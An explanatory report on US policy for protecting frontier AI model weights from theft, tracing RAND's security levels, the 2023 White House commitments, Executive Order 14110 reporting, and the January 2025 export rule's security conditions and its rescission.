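# US policy on securing AI model weights: from the requirements of 2023–2025 to voluntary partnership, and what followed

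## Model weights, the risk of theft and the kinds of rule a government can use

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer. In 2023 the US government began treating the protection of these files as a matter of national security. It relied at first on reporting duties and a planned export rule, and from 2025 mostly on voluntary arrangements with the companies that build frontier models. These are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. How much of this policy was compulsory depends on what a thief can take from a developer and what a government can do to a developer that fails to prevent the theft.

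### What a copy of the weights is worth

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters of that arithmetic to improve the outputs, and the final values are the weights. The American research organisation RAND focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they contain the result of all the data, methods and computing time that went into training. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the work and expense of training. Besides the weights, according to RAND, he needs only the computing power to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments at the time, and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

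A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model weights. It may not even notice the theft, because it still has its own file, and the thief can make as many copies as he likes. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, based on press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

A thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines avoids the safeguards in the developer's service, such as account checks, filters on questions and answers, and staff who look for abuse. The model itself may still be trained to refuse certain requests, but according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary who has the weights could remove such limits and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. Theft is not a concern for models whose developers publish the weights.

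A developer might keep the weights of its newest model on a server that laptops on the office network can reach, with access for dozens of employees and no limit on how much data can leave. An intruder who took over one laptop could copy the weights overnight. This scenario is plausible. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though he expected the practice to fade.

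### Four kinds of loss

If the developer isolated its server properly, it would be protected against weight theft, but much less so against three other losses that policy debates tend to confuse with weight theft.

Training methods can also be stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, examines the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance, so a good method is valuable. It is also hard to protect, because it exists in code, in documents and in people's heads, and a short conversation may be enough to pass it on. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the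 thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

In distillation, a competitor sends a model a great many questions through the ordinary service and trains its own model on the answers, which copies capability without a break-in. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, noted that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of this. He also found it uncertain whether US law forbids it as computer fraud, a breach of copyright law or economic espionage. RAND's 2024 report lists distillation among the ways to attack weights, but developers have to counter it by spotting suspicious customers, because guarding the file better does not help. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes how a rival could combine theft with distillation by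 stealing an unreleased model and then distilling it into smaller, cheaper ones.

The remaining loss is misuse through the normal service, where someone uses the model for harm while it still runs on the developer's machines. Lohn cites a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, using Anthropic's technology, to attack real victims. In such cases the developer still has its logs and can close the account. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, describes a breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release. This breach also belongs under misuse, because the group could use the model but the essay does not claim that it got a copy of the weights.

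### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report provided the field's common scale for rating how well AI model weights are protected against theft. The report draws on interviews with more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to obtain weights and estimates which attackers could manage each. Each security level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system can withstand, and has a benchmark listing the measures that a system at that level would probably need.

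| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Some of what it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic encryption, access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; monitoring of copies |
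| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Dedicated machines; access only through software that hampers copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely separate network; eight independent layers of security |

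The poorly isolated server could pass at SL2 if the developer encrypts the file, records who opens it and keeps no copies on laptops. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks once a system reaches that level. The server fails at SL3 because too many people and programs can reach the file directly.

The SL4 limit on output works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers are short pieces of text. If the hardware limited output to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 230 days to extract a two-terabyte file. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, and others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The experts generally agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some held that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others that no system could seriously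 hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that a developer would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later kept the original levels, renaming them "weight security levels", and added five "insight security levels" for training methods, based on the same five classes of attacker. A developer might then reasonably secure its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second.

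In the more practical revision, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn RAND's outline of the top level, SL5, into requirements that engineers can build to. They write for a task force that began work in March 2025 and whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would disconnect the whole development network from the internet. Within that network, the weights would sit in "enclaves", each in a single building and running only approved, signed code. A physical limit on bandwidth would hinder copying the weights out even if other defences failed. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, which the draft concedes may rule out training one model across several distant sites. The draft also covers more than RAND's report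 did, protecting research code, inputs and outputs as well as weights, and guarding against sabotage as well as theft. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without the government's powers.

### Where the developers stand

No developer has published an independent audit against this scale, so every assessment is an estimate. The most recent, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at broadly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run in parts of its systems. It also limits outgoing data, but through the network and not yet in hardware, which SL4 requires. The essay relies on what companies have disclosed and argues for stronger security, so its rating is only an informed judgement.

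*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes ASL-3, the security standard Anthropic sets for its more capable models. The standard covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programmes. It excludes states that develop new attacks for a chosen target, for which Anthropic expects to need a higher standard. In July 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) described most frontier labs as unprepared for the most capable states. The institute has a stake because it convened the SL5 task force, but no source here puts the industry as a whole at SL4. It is disputed whether that reflects underinvestment or a sensible response to the threats of the day.

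### Who checks, and what follows from failure

Five federal bodies share the work on the government's side:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and has no power to punish.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models and makes agreements with developers.
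- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, can exchange information about threats with companies.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to defend their networks.

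The government's options for dealing with the poorly isolated server depend on the kind of rule it uses. Under a voluntary commitment, the weakest kind, the developer announces that it will isolate its weights, checks its own progress, and risks criticism if it leaves the server as it was. A negotiated agreement adds a second party, such as CAISI, which may inspect whatever the terms allow. Either side can withdraw without breaking the law. The terms matter a great deal because a pre-deployment evaluation tests what a model can do before its release and doesn't examine the server that holds the weights.

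A reporting duty legally requires a developer to tell the government how it protects its weights. The developer faces a penalty if it fails to report or lies, but it does not have to meet any security standard. If office laptops can reach the server holding the weights, the developer fulfils the duty by reporting this truthfully and does not have to cut off their access. Officials may then use the report to press for changes or ask Congress for more power.

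A procurement condition does set a standard, but only for companies that want government contracts. The purchasing department or an assessor checks compliance, and a developer that fails loses the contract. The Defense Department already has a certification scheme of this kind for its contractors, and RAND borrowed from it for the SL3 benchmark. Procurement conditions and reporting duties can be ranked only roughly. A reporting duty applies to every company in its scope but requires very little, while a procurement condition requires much more but companies can avoid it by selling to other customers.

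Export licences are stronger, since a company that needs one may not go ahead without it. They apply to transfers, such as sending weights to a data centre abroad or releasing them to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law calls a deemed export. BIS can refuse a licence or attach security conditions to it, and it can fine a company that breaks them or bar it from exporting. But a licence requirement does not stop thieves, who will ignore it. A developer also needs no licence to keep weights on a server in Virginia that only Americans can access, so BIS has no occasion to ask how well that server is isolated.

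Only a security mandate applies to a server regardless of where it is or who the customers are. The law sets the standard, a regulator inspects or orders an audit, and a developer that fails can be fined or lose permission to operate the model. The US government already imposes such mandates in other industries. Lohn points to the cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways, which both the Biden and Trump administrations upheld, and suggests that CISA may be able to issue something similar to AI developers, or at least require them to report breaches. A mandate also needs a standard against which an inspector can test a developer. RAND says it did not write its benchmarks as a compliance regime. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes closer because it builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, but this first version covers only the highest security level, and only the measures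 at that level that take years to prepare.

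## What Washington asked of developers from 2023 to January 2025

The Biden administration first obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July 2023. Three months later it added a requirement to report on the protection of model weights, which it used once. It waited until its last days to write an order that would have held some developers to a security standard, and the standard would have applied only on federal land.

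### The commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises to the White House. These included investing in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023). *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that each company would treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property" and limit access "to those whose job function requires access". Each would also run a programme to detect insider threats, consistent with the protection it gave its most valuable trade secrets.

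These measures are sensible, but how strict they are depends on the company's own practices. A developer that guarded its other secrets poorly could guard its weights just as poorly and still meet the commitment. The limit on access also depends on how the company defines a job, so dozens of engineers may have the weights if their work requires them. Nor does the limit address office laptops that can reach the server. The commitment therefore requires less than RAND's SL3.

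Breaking the promise carried little legal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, could pursue a company that did so for unfair or deceptive conduct. But the commission would first have to learn of the breach.

The administration presented the commitments as temporary. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes them as lasting until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

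### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that were useful in many settings and capable of tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

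The companies had to report on three matters:

- their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights";
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

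Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also covered any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough internal connections. A cluster at that threshold would need nearly twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed to perform 10^26 operations, and real training runs take longer because they fall short of that speed.

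Section 4.2 of the order required companies only to provide "information, reports, or records" and set no standard of protection. The order also asked NIST to write guidelines and best practices for developers, including a supplement on AI to its existing advice on secure software, but developers did not have to follow them. It went further for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, directing officials to take steps to make NIST's AI risk guidelines mandatory, in whole or in part.

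The legal basis probably explains part of the difference. Section 4.2 rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. BIS later set out its reading of the act in the Federal Register (2024), relying on a provision that allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and to inspect a company's records and premises. This gives the government strong powers to gather information, but doesn't let it tell a company how to store a file. The government did not use all of these powers, since neither the order nor the later proposal provided for inspections of the places where companies kept their weights.

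BIS used this power on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, when it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The act bars publication of confidential business information in the companies' answers about their weights unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the survey uncovered weak security or led anyone to fix it.

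The order addressed theft only for developers that meant to keep their weights private. For published weights, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting publication later. Developers could continue publishing in the meantime.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

A single survey goes out of date quickly in this industry. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed to make the survey a standing requirement. Any American person or company planning a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above the threshold would have to notify BIS every quarter. The proposal also covered foreign branches of American companies and anyone located in the United States. It left biological models to a separate survey.

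A developer planning in April to start a large training run in September would have had to email BIS by 15 April, because each notice covered the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had to answer within 30 days. It would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to provide any clarification BIS requested. A developer with no further plans would still have had to confirm this to BIS for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

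The questions had to cover the three topics in the executive order, including possession and protection of the weights. BIS added a fourth category for other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. This would have let BIS ask about much more than the order listed, such as a suspected break-in.

BIS gave two reasons for asking about security. The armed forces might build these models into equipment and software, so the government needed to know which ones were secure enough. It also needed to judge whether to act "to prevent the theft or misuse of dual-use foundation models" by foreign adversaries and others. This reasoning implies that officials would learn what the companies were doing before deciding on standards. That order is reasonable, but the proposal set no consequence for a company whose answers revealed poor security.

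The rule would also have applied to few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15, which is a light burden for firms of this size. But BIS also acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold lay above all or virtually all models then in use, so most weights that could have been stolen in September 2024 fell outside the rule. The rule would have been useful mainly for the next generation of models, which BIS would have heard about before training began.

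The proposed reporting rule was never finalized. The public comment period ended on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from mid-November. It was still a proposal on 20 January 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, as the legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* record.

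### The testing agreements of August 2024

While BIS prepared its rule, another part of the Commerce Department was making agreements with the same companies. On 29 August 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), they set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after public release. They also provided for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and reducing those risks.

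The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The announced terms also did not address theft. Testing could show how much damage a stolen model might do, but not how well the company protected it from theft. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements.

Through these two channels, the government in 2024 could require companies to report how they protected their weights and could test what their models could do if the companies agreed. It could not make a developer improve its security in response to what it learned.

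### The national security memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which explicitly treated weights as a target for foreign intelligence services. It introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using a model's capabilities if someone other than the developer possessed it. Weights are the main example, but training data and code also count in some cases.

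The memorandum described foreign states as "almost certainly" trying to obtain American AI advances. It made it government policy to protect the industry's intellectual property and infrastructure from them and to help companies where necessary. Its tasks, however, fell on federal agencies:

- The National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, had 90 days to review whether intelligence priorities paid enough attention to threats against American AI.
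- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and other departments had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. They then had to keep reducing those risks as far as the law allowed.
- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to critical technical artifacts or to training methods.

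The last of these could have affected a company directly, because a foreign investor may lawfully buy what a spy would have to steal. It covered weights and also training methods, which Section 4.2 of the earlier order had not clearly covered. But it applied only to companies that took foreign money in a transaction the committee could review.

The memorandum confirmed that testing would be voluntary. The AI Safety Institute became the government's main contact for developers and had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It also had to issue guidance for developers on dangerous capabilities, misuse and risk management, but the listed topics did not include protecting weights against theft. A classified annex dealt with further national security issues, so the public text may not contain the whole policy.

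The memorandum's deadlines weakened it further. The 90-day review of intelligence priorities was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office, and the 180-day tasks were due in April. The next administration would therefore decide how much of the work on foreign theft to carry out.

### Security terms for data centres on federal land

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, on 14 January 2025, six days before his term ended. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land that they could lease to private companies for very large AI data centres, with full operation planned by the end of 2027. In the same month, BIS issued an export rule with its own security conditions for weights.

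Applicants would submit a plan of their "lab-security measures", including rules on staff access, and the departments would weigh those measures when choosing the winners. The lease would require the company to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security to protect everything it developed, used or stored at the site, "including AI model weights". This duty would also cover weights the company handled elsewhere as part of its work at the site.

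This went well beyond Executive Order 14110, which a company with poor security could have satisfied by describing it honestly. Under a federal lease, the same company would have been in breach. To get the land, a company would also have had to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating its models, an arrangement like that of August 2024. The lease would have required it to report its investors and to limit the role of any whom the departments considered a security risk.

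The Defense Department had a year to issue separate regulations on protecting the computing hardware at its sites, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same requirements on its own sites, as far as the law allowed. Those regulations would have drawn on the strictest tier of the rules that cloud companies must meet to serve federal agencies.

The order left open which security standards would apply to weights. NIST and the AI Safety Institute were to choose from existing ones, and RAND had not written its benchmarks for this purpose. The order also directed the AI Safety Institute to develop security guidelines for training and operating frontier models. The departments had discretion over the lease terms, which they had to include only to the extent consistent with their legal powers and the national interest.

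The larger limit was that developers could avoid these requirements by building on private land, just as they could avoid a procurement condition by not selling to the government. Federal sites might have attracted companies struggling to find land and permits, but the order did nothing to secure weights already stored in private data centres.

The lease framework was due by 30 June 2025. According to CounselStack's notes, Trump revoked the order on 23 July, well before the hardware regulations were due.

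| Instrument | Legal force | What it said about weights | Did it take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary, with some risk of consumer-protection action over a broken promise | Limit access to unreleased weights by job function; watch for insider threats | Yes, for 15 companies by September 2023 |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2, October 2023 | Binding duty to report | Report who owns and holds the weights and how the company protects them; no standard | Yes, through one mandatory survey in January 2024; revoked 20 January 2025 |
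| AI Safety Institute agreements, August 2024 | Voluntary and not legally binding | No announced terms on protecting weights; access to models for testing | Yes |
| BIS proposed rule, September 2024 | Would have been a binding duty to report | The same questions as the 2023 order, with quarterly notices | No |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Directions to federal agencies, not to developers | Weights are "critical technical artifacts" to protect from foreign intelligence | Yes, but the deadlines for work on foreign theft fell after 20 January 2025 |
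| Executive Order 14141, January 2025 | Condition of leasing federal land | Follow security standards that protect weights, which NIST was still to select | In force for six months; revoked about three weeks after the lease framework was due |

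## The export rule of January 2025 and its security conditions

On 13 January 2025, a day before Biden signed the order on federal land, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on exporting advanced AI. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. It also set detailed security standards for the foreign data centres that held those weights, whereas the order on federal land left NIST to choose the standards.

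The rule covered advanced chips as well as weights. It took effect at once as an "interim final rule", which an agency can issue before collecting public comments. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security conditions.

### What entry 4E091 covered

American exporters check the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code, to see whether a product needs a licence. The new entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 reporting duty. Parameters meant any value that a model learns in training. The count of operations excluded data collection and preparation but included later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular task, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

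BIS used computing power as a stand-in for capability because a model's performance tends to rise with the amount of computation used to train it. Developers also set this amount before training starts, so they would have known early whether a model was likely to need a licence. BIS did not restrict smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

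A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations after 16 months using a quarter of the computation. The new model would be just as dangerous if stolen but would not need a licence. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

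Entry 4E091 did not apply to published weights. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for now the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. A company could also train an open model further and keep the result private without needing an export licence, as long as the added training did not exceed 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a training total defined in the rule, whichever was higher.

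The entry also exempted a closed model if its developer had used less computing power to train it than would be needed to match the best open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could be exported without a licence, but one trained with 5 × 10^26 could not. Developers could decide for themselves whether a model was exempt, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or they could ask BIS to decide.

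This makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one he can download. But the published model could come from any country, so a strong Chinese release would have loosened the controls on American closed models. The exemption also meant, oddly, that a developer needed permission to put a covered model in a guarded data centre abroad but could publish the same weights for anyone to download.

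BIS also claimed authority over some weights produced outside the United States. If a company in Singapore trained a covered model on advanced chips subject to US export rules, the model's weights would have fallen under the same licensing rules as weights produced in the United States.

### The licence and the exception for allies

The rule would have required a licence to send covered weights to any foreign country, to move them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them to a new holder within a country. BIS justified this worldwide requirement by pointing out that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model.

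The rule made a large exception for companies based in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could receive covered weights without a licence if any ultimate parent company was also based in one of these places and the facility met the security conditions. The facility could be anywhere except Macau and the countries in a group that BIS calls D:5, which includes China and Russia.

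Companies based elsewhere could apply for a licence, but BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The regulation limits this presumption to recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the list, although the rule's introduction at one point describes it as applying to every application for covered weights.

A Californian developer, for example, might have an unpublished model trained on 5 × 10^26 operations, more than it would take to match the best open model, and want to keep a copy in Japan to serve customers there faster. It could use the exception if the copy went to its own Japanese subsidiary or to a data centre run by another American or Japanese company. Before sending the weights, the developer would have to make sure that the facility met the security conditions, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*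 explains.

Next, the developer wants a copy in Poland, which was not on the list. The developer could still use the exception if an American company ran the Polish data centre to the same standards. If a Polish company ran the data centre, it would need a licence and would probably not get one. Sending the copy from Japan instead of California would make no difference.

| Location of the copy | Company that receives it | Outcome under the rule |
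|---|---|---|
| Japan | Based in the United States or a listed ally | No licence, if the facility meets the security conditions |
| Japan | Based outside the list | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Poland | Based in the United States or a listed ally | No licence, if the facility meets the security conditions |
| Poland | Based in Poland | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| China | Any | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

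Polish customers could have used the model over the internet in any of these cases. The rule added no restrictions on access through applications or programming interfaces (which let other software send questions to a model), so it did nothing to prevent distillation.

### The security conditions

The conditions for storing covered weights came from three paragraphs of guidelines that BIS wrote mainly for overseas data centres buying American chips in bulk. BIS called approved buyers "validated end users". A facility holding covered weights under the exception for allies had to meet these conditions even if its operator had not applied for that status.

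The paragraph on baseline security required the following:

- The data centre had to follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, known as SP 800-53, at a level consistent with FedRAMP High. This is the strictest tier of the federal programme for approving cloud services. The rule added nine further controls from the same catalogue.
- The operator had to treat advanced weights, and proprietary training techniques, as information needing high protection against disclosure, tampering and loss of access.
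- An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year and make the certification available to BIS.
- The rooms that housed the servers could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, or the site needed an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

The paragraph on AI-specific security incorporated the NSA's advice on deploying AI systems securely, making its recommendations mandatory. It also required operators to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. Operators had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, monitor its output, and limit that output to the rate needed for the interface's legitimate purpose. If an intruder could extract the weights through an interface within six months at that rate, the interface had to be narrow and well defined, such as a service that only answers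 questions.

For a two-terabyte file, the six-month test works out to about 127 kilobytes a second. Any interface that allowed more would have needed the narrower design. RAND's example limit of 100 kilobytes would have passed. A popular chatbot's total text output far exceeds the 127-kilobyte rate, but its operator could still have run it by giving customers only the question-and-answer service.

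The paragraph on staff required the operator to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. The operator had to deny unescorted access to people on American sanctions lists and to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another D:5 country. Former employees of companies based in those countries needed additional checks. The operator also had to run a programme to detect insider threats, following CISA guidance.

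These conditions covered much of SL3 on RAND's scale, including dedicated machines, restricted interfaces and defences against insiders. The output limits partly met SL4, but the rule did not require hardware to enforce them. It also did not require a separate network or the isolated storage that RAND expects at SL4. The conditions would probably have stopped many criminals, but RAND's scale suggests that they would not reliably have stopped a leading state agency.

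The conditions were still far stricter than anything the US government had previously asked of developers, and they came close to a security mandate for covered weights held abroad. An outside assessor would have tested the data centre against a written standard, and a developer would have broken export law by sending weights to one that failed. Validated end users also had to keep records for five years and accept BIS audits, and they could lose their supply of chips.

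### Weights kept in the United States

None of these storage conditions would have applied to a developer's own server in Virginia, even if the developer used it to serve foreign customers over the internet. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", so a developer that showed its weights to a visiting foreign researcher might have needed a licence. But the rule exempted the permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or in one of the listed allies. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could therefore work with the weights without a licence, even if the company controlled access loosely.

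BIS also warned American cloud companies about foreign customers. A provider that helped to train a covered model for a customer whose parent company was based in a country not on the list should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for helping the customer break export law. The warning might have caught some planned transfers to foreign parent companies, but it did nothing to secure the machines that held the weights before any transfer.

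These limits meant that BIS could not regulate some of the places where weights might be stolen. It wrote at length about theft, and rightly noted that exporting a model gives thieves another place to attack. But it also stated that developers held their best closed models closely, so the most valuable weights were probably in American facilities, where the conditions did not apply. A developer that found the foreign standards too expensive could keep its weights in the United States, under whatever protection it chose.

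On the day Trump took office, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025). The paper urged the administration to work with the companies and the security agencies to develop and verify stronger security protocols for frontier AI facilities in the United States. It then recommended extending comparable standards abroad, and described the rule's programme for validated end users as a possible way to do so, if BIS implemented it well.

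### The objections and BIS's case for the rule

The strongest opposition came from companies that sold chips or computing power, which objected mostly to the chip controls. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Oracle, a cloud company, warned that the rule would shift business to Chinese rivals. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to lift the quantity limits on countries outside the allied list.

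The default allowance for a country outside the list was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 through 2027 combined, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An American cloud company with the broadest form of approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place at most a quarter outside the listed countries, and no more than 7% in any one unlisted country.

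Partner governments objected to being left off the list. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on it, and the European Commission complained that the rule restricted some member states and their companies. Poland, a NATO ally, faced the same default allowance as countries that were not US allies. The list also affected access to weights. A Polish data-centre company would have struggled to get a licence for a covered model, while an American competitor in Poland could have held it without one.

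BIS had answered some of these complaints in the rule itself. It argued that a worldwide requirement was necessary because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. It offered exceptions for small orders and approved data centres, and a country could double its allowance by giving Washington security assurances. A local company that met the security guidelines could apply for its own allowance, which would rise to more than six times the default national allowance by 2027. BIS intended this to keep such companies about a year behind the largest training clusters. It also considered its choice of listed countries reasonable because those governments had taken steps to prevent the diversion of advanced technology.

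This is a fair answer to the criticism that the rule would have cut most of the world off from American AI, but it is less convincing on cost. BIS expected only about 800 additional submissions, but that figure leaves out lost sales and the possibility that rejected buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. It is hard to know how much business American companies would have lost, since the limits never came into operation.

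The case against the weight controls was weaker. They affected only the few companies with unpublished models above the threshold, and those companies could store weights in most of the world if they protected them. The main cost would have been upgrading and certifying data centres, which is modest for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model but may be harder for a smaller hosting company to afford. The unequal treatment of companies from unlisted countries was a more serious problem. A Polish company, for example, could meet every security condition and still face a presumption of denial.

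### The announcement of 13 May 2025

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) claimed that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

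These reasons broadly matched the objections to the chip limits, but they did not explain why BIS should also give up the security conditions for weights. The weight controls did not depend on how many chips a country could buy, so BIS could have removed the quantity limits and kept entry 4E091, perhaps with a longer list of allies. Instead it dropped the whole rule. On the same day it issued new guidance on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei and on the use of advanced chips to train AI models, so it was not giving up export controls on AI altogether.

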